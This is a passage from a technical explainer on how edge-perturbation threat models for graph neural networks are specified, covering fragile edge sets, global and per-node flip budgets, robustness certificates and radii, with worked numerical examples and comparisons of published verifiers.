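# Specifying which edges an attacker may change in a graph neural network: fragile edges, global budgets and per-node budgets

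## Graphs, graph neural networks and what a robustness claim needs

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges). People use these models to detect fraud, sort scientific papers by topic and predict how proteins fit together. The model uses an object's links as well as its own data to make a prediction about it, which often makes the prediction more accurate. But a person who can add or remove a few links may then be able to change the prediction for an account or a paper without changing its own data. Calling a model robust means that this cannot happen, but the claim is meaningless until someone specifies which links the person may change and how many.

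### Nodes, edges and message passing

In a directed graph, the ordered pair (u, v) represents an edge from node u to node v, and (v, u) is a different edge. A graph with N nodes has an N × N adjacency matrix A, with a 1 in row u and column v if there is an edge from u to v and a 0 otherwise. An undirected edge is represented as two directed edges, (u, v) and (v, u). Each node also has a list of numbers called its features. If a node represents a scientific paper, for example, its features might record which words occur in the text. The clean graph is the graph before any attack.

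Most graph neural networks work by message passing, a scheme that *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out as a common framework for at least eight earlier models. Every node starts with its features as its vector, and each layer of the network then computes a new vector for every node from the old ones. In the form that Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, use, layer k computes

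$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_1^{(k)} h_v^{(k-1)} + W_2^{(k)}\, \mathrm{aggr}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\} + b^{(k)}\right)$$

Here N(v) is the set of incoming neighbours of v, the nodes with an edge pointing to v. The layer combines their vectors into one (the "aggr" step) and multiplies the result by a weight matrix. It multiplies v's own vector by a second matrix, then adds the two products and a constant vector b. Finally, ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. Training sets the matrices and b, which are the same for all nodes.

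The aggregation is usually a sum, a mean or a maximum, taken entry by entry. Suppose that a node t has three incoming neighbours, a, b and c, with features 1, 1 and 4, and that another node d has feature 0 and no edge to t. The sum is 6, the mean 2 and the maximum 4. Deleting the edge from a changes the sum to 5 and the mean to 2.5 but leaves the maximum at 4. Inserting an edge from d instead changes only the mean, which falls to 1.5. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) worked out in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* what each operation preserves in general. A sum can preserve the entire collection of neighbours, including repetitions, if the network first encodes the features suitably. A mean preserves only the proportions in which values occur, and a maximum discards how often they occur. An edge change that has a large effect under one aggregation may therefore have none under another.

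Each layer carries information across one edge. After the first layer, t's vector depends on t and its incoming neighbours. In the second layer, t aggregates its neighbours' vectors, which already contain the features of their own incoming neighbours. After L layers, the prediction for t can depend only on nodes with a path of at most L edges to t. These nodes are the receptive field of t, and L layers are usually said to reach L hops.

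This makes it easier to prove something about t, because the proof can ignore the rest of the graph. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, cut the matrices down to the target's neighbourhood for this reason. (They count the input as a layer, so their L-layer network reaches L−1 hops.) Deleting edges can only shrink the receptive field, but inserting an edge can bring in a node from anywhere in the graph. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, judged the problem with insertions too large on the usual node-classification benchmarks, so they allowed only deletions there.

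All this concerns node classification, in which the network assigns each node the class with the largest entry in the node's final vector. In graph classification, a readout step pools the final vectors of all nodes, for example by adding them, and the network assigns one class to the whole graph. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of each: classifying papers in a citation database is node classification, and classifying drug molecules by function is graph classification. Because the readout includes every node, a verifier for graph classification cannot ignore distant nodes, but the benchmark graphs are usually small.

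### When the attacker acts

An attacker may change the graph before training (poisoning), so that the network learns from corrupted data, or after training (evasion), when the weights are fixed. The difference matters a lot when computing a worst case, because an evasion attack leaves one known function to evaluate on altered graphs, whereas in a poisoning attack each altered graph yields a different network.

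Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, objected that the distinction blurs in node classification. The same graph is commonly used for both training and prediction, so the nodes to be classified are already present, without labels, during training. Changing the "test data" therefore also changes the training data, and they considered it unrealistic to assume fixed weights in that setting. The objection is a good one when an operator retrains after every change to the graph, but much weaker when the operator trains once and then applies the model for months to a changing graph.

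The edge budgets and guarantees that follow assume fixed weights, so the guarantees no longer hold once someone retrains the model on an altered graph. Guarantees against poisoning are less developed, and Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) still call them "largely underexplored" in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. They found that the leading method for images, which splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, fails on graphs. On the citation graph Cora-ML, dividing the edges among more than about 50 parts leaves each part with almost no connections.

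### The margin

For each node the last layer produces one score per class. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. While it is positive against every rival the prediction stands, and once it falls below zero against any of them the prediction has changed. (At exactly zero there is a tie, and conventions differ.)

The five-node example can serve again. Let the network have one layer and two classes, "genuine" and "fraudulent". The score for "genuine" is the aggregated message arriving at t, and the score for "fraudulent" is always 1.6. On the clean graph all three versions of the network predict "genuine". Their margins under four versions of the graph are:

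| Aggregation | Clean graph | Delete the edge from a | Delete the edge from c | Insert an edge from d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Max | 2.4 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 2.4 |

The network with max aggregation is robust to one edge change if the attacker can only insert the edge from d, but not if the attacker can delete any one existing edge. The network and the graph are the same in both cases, and only the specification of the attacker differs.

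Whether a prediction is robust depends on its worst-case margin, which is the smallest margin over all rival classes and all graphs the attacker can produce (the admissible set). If the worst-case margin is positive, the prediction is robust with respect to that set.

### Failed attacks and certificates

If an attacker deletes the edge from a in the mean network, the margin rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The attack fails and the node looks more robust than before, although deleting the edge from c would have changed the prediction. A failed attack is evidence only about the graphs the attacker tried, which in a real search are a small fraction of the admissible set.

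Defences for graph networks show how misleading such failures can be. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 published defences and picked seven, mostly the most cited of their kind, before running any experiment. They then designed attacks against each one. All seven were less robust than their inventors had reported, and some did worse than an undefended network. One of the seven, SVD-GCN, replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified approximation, which filters out the edges that a well-known earlier attack inserts. Mujkanovic and colleagues steered their attack towards edges that survive the approximation, and the defence collapsed. The original evaluations had shown only that SVD-GCN stopped an attack that was not designed against it, which is a much weaker claim than robustness.

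A certificate is a guarantee that no graph in the admissible set changes the prediction. For the sum network with one deletion, three evaluations cover every case. The margins are 3.4, 3.4 and 0.4, all positive, so no attack of that kind, known or unknown, can change the prediction. A model's robustness therefore lies between the lower bound given by certificates and the upper bound given by attacks. A certificate covers only the stability of a prediction, so a wrong prediction can also be certified.

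Checking every case soon becomes impractical. An attacker who controls n possible edges and faces no other limit can produce 2ⁿ graphs, which is more than a trillion when n = 40. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) shows that the problem is NP-complete even for a single fixed network, so no known method is fast on all instances. Verifiers handle this in two ways.

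Given enough time, an exact verifier returns the correct result, either "robust" or "not robust". Hojny and colleagues, for example, write the network and the attacker's limits as constraints and use a solver to minimise the margin. If the solver proves that the minimum is positive, the node is certified robust. If it finds any permitted graph with a negative margin, that graph is a working attack. A run that hits its time limit may establish neither result.

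An incomplete verifier is faster but leaves some cases undecided. Zügner and Günnemann, whose attacker changes features rather than edges, replace the exact minimisation with an easier one over a larger set of possibilities. The easier minimum is never higher than the true one. If it is 0.2, the true worst-case margin is at least 0.2 and the node is robust. If it is −0.3, the true margin could be −0.3 or 0.1, so the case is undecided. When such a method certifies 60% of the nodes in a graph, we still don't know how many of the other 40% are actually vulnerable.

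The two kinds can work together. Lu and colleagues start from a fast test with three possible results: an attack exists, no attack exists, or unknown. If the result is unknown, their program picks one edge whose status is still open and runs the test on two smaller problems, one with the edge present and one with it absent. The test always gives a definite result once no edge is open, so the search is exact, but in the worst case the number of steps is exponential in the number of open edges.

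### Why a graph needs a written specification

The first two papers on edge attacks appeared in 2018 and assumed different attackers. Zügner and colleagues presented their work as the first study of adversarial attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features. Their algorithm, Nettack, changes both edges and features. They distinguished the target from the nodes the attacker controls, since a fraudster might use a few hijacked accounts to shift the prediction for an account he cannot touch. They capped the total number of changes and required the altered graph to pass a statistical test on its node degrees (the number of edges at each node). Dai and colleagues trained a program to add and remove edges using only the target model's predictions. One version of their rules capped the number of changed edges and allowed changes only between nodes a few hops apart. According to Zügner and colleagues,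 Dai's group only deleted edges when attacking node classification, whereas Nettack also inserts them.

Certificates followed in 2019. Zügner and Günnemann covered changed features, and Bojchevski and Günnemann covered changed edges in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*. Both papers borrowed the idea of a certificate from work on images, where the attacker is comparatively easy to describe. Pixel values are continuous, so "a small change" can mean that no pixel changes by more than some small number ε, and a person can check that the picture still shows a cat. Numerical graph features can be treated the same way. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) reports that, on a power-grid benchmark, the share of nodes verified falls from 54.5% at ε = 0.02 to 2.2% at ε = 0.05.

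Changes to edges can't be made arbitrarily small. An entry of the adjacency matrix is 0 or 1, so any ε below 1 would permit no change. The smallest possible change is one flip, which deletes an existing edge or inserts a missing one, and its effect can be anything from trivial to decisive. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a graph of several thousand nodes is still "the same" either. Counting flips is the natural substitute for distance, but a count treats all edges as equally open to the attacker, and in practice they seldom are. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that many published attacks assume a freedom to rewrite arbitrary edges that a real adversary may not have.

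A robustness claim about edges therefore depends on three choices. The set F of fragile edges contains the ordered pairs of nodes that the attacker may flip, by deleting an existing edge or adding a missing one. The global budget B is the maximum number of flips in the whole graph. The local budget b_v is the maximum number of flips at node v, counted here over the edges that point into it. In the five-node example with sum aggregation, let F consist of the three existing edges into t and the missing edge from d. With B = 1, the worst-case margin is 0.4 and the prediction is robust. With B = 2, the attacker deletes the edges from a and c, and the margin drops to −0.6. If B stays at 2 but b_t is 1, the prediction is robust again.

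## Writing down the set of permitted graphs

F, B and the local budgets b_v determine the admissible set, which researchers write in three notations. The notations are nearly equivalent, but their rules for counting changes at a node differ, and this difference alone can change whether a prediction is robust.

### Fixed edges and fragile edges

Let V be the set of nodes and E the set of edges in the clean graph. Bojchevski and Günnemann first set aside the fixed edges E_f, a subset of E that the attacker cannot touch. The fragile edges F can be any pairs outside E_f. If F₊ is the part of F that the attacker chooses to include, the altered graph has the edge set

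$$\tilde{E} = E_f \cup F_+ , \qquad F_+ \subseteq F$$

This gives 2^|F| possible graphs, and the budgets rule out those that are too far from the clean graph:

$$|\tilde{E} \setminus E| + |E \setminus \tilde{E}| \le B$$

$$|\tilde{E}_v \setminus E_v| + |E_v \setminus \tilde{E}_v| \le b_v \quad \text{for every node } v$$

In both lines, the first term counts insertions and the second counts deletions. E_v is the set of edges that belong to node v, and it matters which edges count as belonging to it.

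Both budgets depend only on the final graph, so deleting an edge and then restoring it uses up none of either budget, and neither does including a fragile edge that was already there. Redirecting an edge from one node to another counts as two flips, one deletion and one insertion. Bojchevski and Günnemann call this way of counting a design choice that depends on the application, and there are alternatives, such as counting some flips more heavily than others. They also contrast it with earlier work on PageRank (a score of a node's importance based on links), which limited how many edges a node may have in the final graph. If a node has ten edges, all fragile, and the limit is three, a limit on changes leaves it with between 7 and 13 edges, while a limit on the total would require the attacker to remove at least seven.

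E_f has to contain exactly the existing edges that are not fragile, which is the set E∖F. If an existing edge is in neither E_f nor F, the formula for Ẽ leaves it out of every altered graph, and its absence uses up budget. Even the clean graph is then no longer in the admissible set. Bojchevski and Günnemann are slightly imprecise about this in one experiment. They set F = E, so that the attacker can remove any edge, but they also fix the edges of a spanning tree (a minimal set of edges that connects all the nodes). These two sets overlap, and the sensible reading is that the tree edges are fixed and F contains the rest.

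### The shorter form

Once E_f equals E∖F, there is no need to list it separately. Liu and colleagues drop it as redundant and write

$$E \setminus F \subseteq \tilde{E} \subseteq E \cup F$$

together with the two budget inequalities, using Δ for B and δ_v for b_v. The left-hand inclusion means that every existing edge outside F survives. The right-hand one means that every edge in the altered graph was either there before or belongs to F. The attacker can therefore delete the pairs in F∩E and insert those in F∖E. (Their full definition also gives a permitted range for each node feature. If every range is a single value, only edges can change.)

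The two forms describe the same graphs. A graph of the 2019 kind, Ẽ = (E∖F) ∪ F₊, contains E∖F, and all its edges come from E or F, so both inclusions hold. Conversely, suppose Ẽ satisfies the inclusions, and let F₊ = Ẽ ∩ F. The remaining edges of Ẽ lie outside F, so they all belong to E∖F by the right-hand inclusion, and they include every edge of E∖F by the left-hand inclusion. Hence Ẽ = (E∖F) ∪ F₊.

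The shorter form can easily express the usual settings. If F = E, the attacker can delete any edge but insert none. If F contains only missing edges, the setting is insertion-only. If F = V × V, the attacker can flip any pair, including pairs (v, v), which link a node to itself. Lu and colleagues exclude these self-loops from the full-flip setting, so anyone who writes V × V should say whether it includes them.

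### Fragile pairs as unknown edges

Lu and colleagues arrive at the same set using the notion of an incomplete dataset from database theory. Their incomplete graph sorts every ordered pair of nodes into edges, non-edges and unknown edges. A completion turns each unknown edge into either an edge or a non-edge. If we mark every pair in F as unknown in the clean graph, the completions are exactly the 2^|F| graphs from before. The distance between two graphs without unknown edges is the number of ordered pairs on which they differ. Without local budgets, the admissible set therefore consists of all completions at distance at most B from the clean graph.

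This reading suits their search program, which settles one open edge at a time. It also shows that the definition doesn't need an attacker. Bojchevski and Günnemann mention that fragile edges may be ones whose presence is uncertain. Suppose a program extracted the links of a citation graph from scanned papers, and 40 of its entries are doubtful. If F contains those 40 pairs and B is 5, a certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same if at most five of the doubtful entries are wrong.

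### An example with five fragile pairs

This example uses a one-layer network with sum aggregation and two classes. The margin for the target node t is 1.5 plus a contribution from each incoming neighbour. The clean graph has edges into t from a, b and c, which contribute +2, +1 and −1, so the clean margin is 1.5 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 3.5. Two other nodes, d and e, have no edge to t but would contribute −2 and −1 if they had one.

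Let F contain all five pairs. Deleting the edge from a lowers the margin by 2, and deleting the edge from b lowers it by 1. Deleting the edge from c raises it by 1, so an attacker would leave that edge alone. Inserting the edges from d and e lowers the margin by 2 and 1. With no limit at t beyond the global budget, the worst-case margins are:

| Global budget B | Permitted graphs (all five pairs fragile) | Worst margin, deletions only | Worst margin, insertions only | Worst margin, all five pairs |
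|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 31 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

An attacker who can only delete edges, or only insert them, cannot change the prediction with any budget. An attacker who can do both needs two flips to change it, by deleting the edge from a and inserting the edge from d. If we keep B = 2 but set b_t = 1, only the six graphs with at most one flip remain permitted, and the prediction is robust again, with a worst-case margin of 1.5.

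The second column follows from counting subsets. When the local budgets impose no further limit, the number of permitted graphs is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{B} \binom{|F|}{k}$$

For B = 2 and five pairs this is 1 + 5 + 10 = 16. On real graphs, this number depends heavily on the choice of F. The citation graph Cora, in the version that Lu and colleagues use, has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges. With B = 2, an attacker who can only delete edges can produce about 14.7 million graphs. If the attacker can flip any ordered pair other than a self-loop, F has about 7.3 million members and the same budget permits roughly 27 trillion graphs. The size of F matters even more at larger budgets. When B is 10 and F is large, doubling the size of F multiplies the number of graphs by about a thousand.

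### Which flips count at a node

In the 2019 definition, E_v contains the edges that leave v. Liu and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues, count the edges that enter v. These look like opposite rules, but the models also use the direction of an edge in opposite ways. On the poster for their paper, Bojchevski and Günnemann write one step of their model as

$$H^{(k+1)} = (1-\alpha)\, D^{-1} A\, H^{(k)} + \alpha H^{(0)}$$

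where H holds the class scores of all nodes, α is a number between 0 and 1, and D holds the number of edges leaving each node. Row v of D⁻¹A takes an average over the nodes that v points to, so v receives information along its outgoing edges. In the message-passing networks of the two 2025 papers, v receives it along incoming edges. In both cases, then, b_v limits the changes to the edges through which v receives information.

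Copying the 2019 formula into a message-passing verifier without reversing the arrows counts flips against the wrong node's budget. In the five-pair example, the same budgets, b_v = 1 for every node and B = 2, then give a different worst-case margin. If a flip counts at the node where the edge ends, all five pairs count at t, so the attacker gets one flip and the margin is 1.5. If a flip counts at the node where the edge starts, deleting the edge from a uses a's budget and inserting the edge from d uses d's, so both flips are permitted and the margin falls to −0.5.

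Counting at the start of the edge could reasonably describe a group of hijacked accounts, each able to create or remove only one link before the platform notices. But this is a different attacker, and the budget doesn't limit how many accounts can act together against the target.

The text describing a formula can also be misleading. Lu and colleagues describe their local budget as limiting the changed edges "incident" to a node, which would normally include edges in both directions, but their formula counts only incoming neighbours. If an attacker flips the pairs (u, v) and (v, w), both flips count towards v's budget under the description, but only the first does under the formula. When the text and formula disagree, readers should rely on the formula or, better, the code.

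In an undirected graph, the attacker has to flip both ordered pairs of an edge together, so the global inequality, taken literally, would count two flips. It is more natural to count one, and Lu and colleagues appear to do this, although their definition is for directed graphs. They tested their verifier on MUTAG, an undirected benchmark of 188 molecules, with six combinations of budgets, the smallest of which had B = 1. If changing an edge counted as two flips, that budget would permit no change and all 188 molecules would count as robust. With sum aggregation, only 58 of the 1,128 runs over all six combinations ended in "robust", so a change must have counted as one flip.

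Flipping an edge in an undirected graph uses one unit of local budget at each end, since both nodes gain or lose a neighbour. A node a with b_a = 0 therefore keeps all its edges, even those to neighbours with large budgets. In a directed graph where a flip counts only against the receiving node's budget, b_a = 0 protects only the edges into a, and the attacker can still delete the edge from a to t. If every node in an undirected graph has a budget of 1, no two changed edges can share a node, so a graph with N nodes allows at most N/2 changes.

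### When a budget is redundant

Some budgets look like restrictions but exclude nothing. Let F_v be the fragile pairs that count at node v. In a directed graph, each flip counts at exactly one node, and the attacker can make at most min(b_v, |F_v|) flips at v. The global budget therefore never binds if

$$B \ge \sum_{v} \min(b_v, |F_v|)$$

In a graph with 1,000 nodes, each with three fragile incoming pairs and a local budget of 2, the local budgets cap the total at 2,000 flips. A global budget B therefore excludes further graphs if and only if it is below 2,000.

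Similarly, nobody can make more than B flips at one node or flip more pairs than F_v contains, so the local budget at v never binds if

$$b_v \ge \min(B, |F_v|)$$

For example, if B = 1, every local budget of 1 or more is redundant. Bojchevski and Günnemann set B = |F| and b_v = |F_v| to describe an attacker limited only by F.

In an undirected graph, each flip counts towards the local budgets of both its endpoints, so the global budget B is redundant once it reaches half the sum of the local budgets. B can also be redundant at smaller values. In a star with one central node and five outer nodes, where every local budget is 1 and all five edges are fragile, half the sum is 6/2 = 3, but the attacker can change only one edge because every edge uses the central node's budget.

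For a single target node t, the global budget B can become redundant at a value much smaller than the sum, because only flips that can influence t matter. In a one-layer network, these are flips of pairs that end at t, so raising B above min(b_t, |F_t|) has no effect on t, however many fragile pairs there are elsewhere. With more layers, the pairs that matter are those that can lie on a path to t within the network's reach, including paths the attacker creates by inserting edges.

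A large B may therefore sound more demanding than it is. Liu and colleagues tested a three-layer sum network on all 2,708 nodes of Cora with every edge open to deletion, checking each node against one fixed rival class. They found the following numbers of robust nodes:

| Global budget | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust nodes | 2,544 | 2,404 | 2,259 | 2,251 | 2,251 |

Raising the budget from 10 to 50 made no difference to any node. For a node with at most ten edges in its receptive field, the two budgets are equivalent. For a node with more, the attacker could delete more edges, but this didn't help. We can't tell from the totals how many nodes were of each kind, so a node described as "robust to 50 deletions" may have only four edges in its receptive field and be robust to losing all four.

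### Which certificates carry over

A certificate for one admissible set is also valid for any subset of it. Shrinking F, lowering B or lowering any b_v can only remove graphs from the set, so the certificate doesn't need to be recomputed, provided that the clean graph and the network stay the same. If the set grows, a graph that changes the prediction is still available to the attacker.

A certificate does not carry over to a larger set of graphs. The prediction may well be robust there too, but that requires a separate proof. Many specifications are also not comparable, because neither set contains the other. A certificate for ten deletions does not cover two arbitrary flips, which can include insertions, and a certificate for two arbitrary flips does not cover three deletions.

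The rule helps us interpret experiments. Bojchevski and Günnemann found that considerably more nodes were robust when the attacker could only remove edges than when the attacker could also add them. Their method was exact in that experiment and the local budgets were the same in both settings, so allowing additions could not have increased the number of robust nodes. The size of the gap is therefore the informative part of the result. With an incomplete verifier, even the direction isn't guaranteed, since the method might happen to do better on the harder problem.

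Separate certificates for two sets of graphs cover every graph in either set, but not graphs that combine changes from both. In the five-pair example with B = 2, seven graphs have deletions only and four have insertions only, counting the clean graph in each. Separate certificates therefore cover ten different graphs. An attacker who can both delete and insert edges can reach 16, and the additional six each combine one deletion with one insertion. Five of those six have positive margins, but the sixth, which deletes the edge from a and inserts the edge from d, has a margin of −0.5. The two certificates cover every permitted graph only when B = 1, because the attacker then can't combine changes.

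Published experiments often leave this gap. Liu and colleagues tested deletions and insertions separately. For deletions, F contained every existing edge. For insertions, it contained randomly chosen missing edges, one pointing to each node in the node-classification graphs and three pointing to each node in the graph-classification graphs. A node that passes both tests is robust to deletions within the budget and to insertions from the random sample, but it may still be vulnerable to a deletion combined with an insertion, or to the insertion of an edge outside the sample. Their verifier accepts any F, so they could have tested deletions and insertions together, but F would have been larger, which they report can slow verification considerably.

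The subset rule also determines how much of a certificate still holds when the graph changes slightly. Suppose a certificate covers B = 5 and an edge in F then disappears for reasons unrelated to an attack. Any graph within four flips of the new graph is within five of the old one, so the certificate still covers four more flips. The local budget at the affected node also drops by one. If the edge that disappeared was a fixed edge, the new graph is outside the admissible set and the certificate does not apply to it.

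### The robustness radius

A prediction that is robust at one global budget is also robust at every smaller one. Lu and colleagues define the robustness radius of a prediction as the largest global budget at which it is robust, for a given F and without local budgets. In the example, the radius is 1 when all five pairs are fragile. With deletions only, or with insertions only, no budget is large enough to change the prediction, so the radius has no finite value. A radius therefore can't be interpreted without its F, and the radii for deletions alone and insertions alone don't determine the radius when both are allowed.

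Lu and colleagues computed radii for four-layer networks, letting the attacker delete any existing edge. With sum aggregation on Cora, their program ran out of time on 17 of the 2,708 nodes. It classed 1,447 as "robust", which presumably means that no number of deletions changes the prediction. Another 580 had a radius of 0, so deleting one well-chosen edge changes the prediction. A further 349 had a radius of 1, 172 had a radius of 2, and only 10 had a radius of 5 or more. Across their five node-classification graphs and three aggregations, the largest finite radius was 11.

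Their algorithm can also return −1, which means that the condition already fails on the clean graph. This happens when the reference class is the true label and the network misclassifies the node, but it cannot happen when the reference class is the network's own prediction. Bojchevski and Günnemann's definition allows either reference class, so two people can use the same F and budgets and still report different numbers of robust nodes.

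## Choosing which edges may change

Every certificate and every robustness radius belongs to one F, so someone has to choose F before running a verifier. The choice should follow from what could go wrong with the graph: who is able to create or remove links, or which records might be false. The usual options differ enormously in size. Without self-loops, they look like this on Cora:

| Setting | Pairs in F | Permitted graphs with B = 2 |
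|---|---|---|
| Deletion-only, every edge fragile | 5,429 | 14.7 million |
| Insertion-only, every missing pair fragile | 7,325,127 | 26.8 trillion |
| Full-flip, every pair fragile | 7,330,556 | 26.9 trillion |
| Hand-picked: all pairs that start at one of ten chosen nodes | 27,070 | 366 million |
| Hand-picked: one random missing pair into each node | 2,708 | 3.7 million |

Node pairs without an edge outnumber edges by more than 1,300 to one, so the full-flip set is barely larger than the insertion-only set. At B = 2, more than 99.8% of the graphs in the full-flip set differ from the original only by two inserted edges.

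### Deletion-only sets

Here F is E, or the part of E that the attacker can reach. This describes an attacker who can remove links but not add them, such as a fraud ring that stops trading with accounts already known to be fraudulent, or a saboteur who jams the radio links between sensors. It also describes data faults in which a link drops out while the system is running or a recorded link never existed.

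Deletion-only sets exclude every attack that creates a link, including one that redirects an existing link to a new node. They can also be a weak test on sparse graphs. In a message-passing network, no deletion can affect a node with no incoming edges, so the node is automatically robust. Liu and colleagues avoided such cases on their two fraud graphs, Amazon and Yelp, by testing only nodes with between 2 and 200 nodes in their three-hop incoming neighbourhood.

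If F = E and the budgets impose no limit, the attacker can remove every edge, so a robust node must receive the same class from its own features alone. Lu and colleagues classed 1,447 Cora nodes as robust when they computed radii, which means the model would predict the same class for those nodes without the graph.

### Insertion-only sets

The largest insertion-only set contains every missing pair except self-loops:

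$$F = (V \times V) \setminus \left(E \cup \{(v,v) : v \in V\}\right)$$

It suits settings where links are easy to create and hard for an outsider to remove. Anyone can follow a stranger on a social network, for example, but can't make other people unfollow each other.

Missing data can also be modelled as added edges. A map of protein interactions includes only the interactions that somebody has found, so the true graph may have more edges than the recorded one. Here the recorded graph is the clean graph, and F contains the pairs that nobody has tested. A certificate then means that the prediction would stay the same if up to B more interactions were discovered. If the map is complete but some measurements may fail to arrive later, F should contain existing edges instead, because the clean graph does not yet have the gaps.

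Bojchevski and Günnemann describe this use of a certificate as "treating nature as an adversary". This is pessimistic, since real omissions aren't chosen to do the most damage. A certificate still holds for them, but when certification fails, we learn little about how often ordinary omissions would change the prediction.

### Full-flip sets

An attacker who can write to the database that stores the graph can delete any edge and insert any missing one, so F is V × V minus the self-loops. An evaluator who doesn't know what the attacker can do can also use this set, because a certificate for it holds for every subset at the same budgets.

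However, the full-flip set includes many graphs that could never occur. Liu and colleagues point out that adding or deleting a bond in a MUTAG graph often produces a structure that isn't a valid molecule. A "not robust" result may therefore depend on a graph that no one could present to the model. The set also leaves out changes to node features and the addition of new nodes.

### Hand-picked sets

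An evaluator who knows more about the attacker can write F as a rule. Suppose that the attacker has hijacked a set C of accounts, each of which can create or remove its own outgoing links and can also block incoming ones. Then

$$F = \{(u,v) : u \in C,\ v \ne u\} \cup \{(u,v) \in E : v \in C\}$$

The first part allows both insertions and deletions, and the second allows only deletions. In a graph the size of Cora, ten accounts give the first part 27,070 pairs. If the attacker could also forge incoming links, F would grow to 54,050 pairs, which is still less than 1% of the full-flip set. The risk is that the rule is wrong, for example because the attacker has an eleventh account, which the certificate would not cover.

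A rule for F also has to match how the edges are formed. Liu and colleagues keep one type of edge from each fraud graph. On Amazon, these edges link users who have reviewed the same product. One new review of a product with 200 reviewers therefore adds up to 200 edges, so a budget of B = 5 would rule out an ordinary act. On Yelp, the edges link reviews by the same user. Two unlinked reviews therefore have different authors, and nobody can add an edge between them without changing who wrote one of them.

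No choice of F can fix this, because F only specifies which pairs may be flipped and the budgets only limit how many. A large enough B would cover the 200 new links, but it would also permit any other 200 flips in F. The alternative is to define the threat in terms of the underlying records, such as "at most three new reviews", and work out which graphs can result, which requires a different kind of admissible set.

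### New nodes as fragile edges

Attackers often create new accounts instead of using existing ones. This is called node injection, and Hojny and colleagues list it separately from edge changes. A fixed set of nodes can still represent it if the graph includes k reserved nodes that start with no edges, F contains the pairs that connect them to the rest of the graph and to each other, and their features can take any permitted value. Adding five reserved nodes to Cora gives 27,100 fragile pairs, or 13,540 if the new nodes can only send links to existing ones. k limits how many nodes the attacker can create, and B limits how many links those nodes can have.

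Liu and colleagues' definition can express this, since it combines F with a permitted range for each feature of each node. The reserved nodes get wide ranges, and every other node's features are each limited to a single value. Their verifier accepts edge and feature changes together, although they tested them separately. Ranges are slightly too permissive for features like Cora's, which record whether a word occurs, because a range from 0 to 1 also includes values such as 0.5. A certificate would still be valid, but an attack that the verifier finds might use a value that the feature can't take.

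In node classification, a reserved node without edges sends no messages, so it has no effect on the clean predictions. But in graph classification, a readout that adds up the vectors of all nodes would include the reserved ones even when they have no edges. The attacker could then change the prediction by choosing the reserved nodes' features, without using any of the edge budget. To prevent this, the readout has to skip each reserved node until it has an edge.

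### How an insertion changes the receptive field

Inserting an edge can bring distant nodes into the receptive field of a target t, so a verifier has to compute the field on E ∪ F, which contains every edge of every permitted graph. If the attacker can only delete edges, E ∪ F equals E, and the clean receptive field is enough.

Suppose a two-layer network classifies t, and the clean graph consists of two separate chains, a → b → t and w → x → y. The receptive field of t is t, b and a. If F contains the missing pair (y, t), the attacker can attach the second chain to t, so the field must now include y and x, but not w, which is three edges away. Cutting the graph down to the clean receptive field before running the verifier would remove y and the fragile pair. The verifier may then return "robust" for a prediction that the insertion would change.

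Liu and colleagues write that only nodes in the target's K-hop incoming neighbourhood can affect its prediction, where K is the number of layers. If the attacker can insert edges, this is true only when the neighbourhood is computed from E ∪ F. They don't state this condition explicitly, but their constraints for the aggregation step do include the pairs in F.

A global budget can narrow the receptive field a little, since a path can use at most B missing pairs. With a full-flip set, however, the receptive field is the whole graph even at B = 1, because one insertion can connect any node directly to t. The same paper's encoding needs up to N² yes-or-no variables for the edges in a field of N nodes. That is 400 variables for 20 nodes and 7.3 million for all 2,708 nodes of Cora.

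Deletion is more complicated in graph convolutional networks, a common type in which the weight of each message depends on the degrees of the nodes at both ends. In a two-layer network on the undirected chain t–u–w–x, the features of x can't reach t. But deleting the edge between w and x lowers the degree of w, which gives w's message to u more weight and so changes the result at t. For this reason, Hojny and colleagues note that two hops are enough for two layers in their own networks but not in graph convolutional ones. Deletion still can't add to the nodes whose features reach t, but the verifier has to track edges one hop further out.

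### Two perturbation sets in one paper

The difference in size led Hojny and colleagues to define two admissible sets, one for each task. Let A* be the adjacency matrix of the clean graph and A that of the altered graph. The notation ‖·‖₀ means the number of non-zero entries, and A_v is column v of the matrix, which holds the edges into v. With B and b_v for the budgets, the set for graph classification is

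$$\mathcal{P}_1(A^*) = \{A \in \{0,1\}^{N \times N} : A = A^{\top},\ \|A - A^*\|_0 \le 2B,\ \|A_v - A^*_v\|_0 \le b_v \text{ for all } v\}$$

The condition A = Aᵀ keeps the graph undirected, and the factor of 2 makes each undirected flip count once. Any pair of nodes may change, so this is a full-flip set. As written, the definition also lets the attacker add self-loops, which are the diagonal entries of the matrix.

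The set for node classification is

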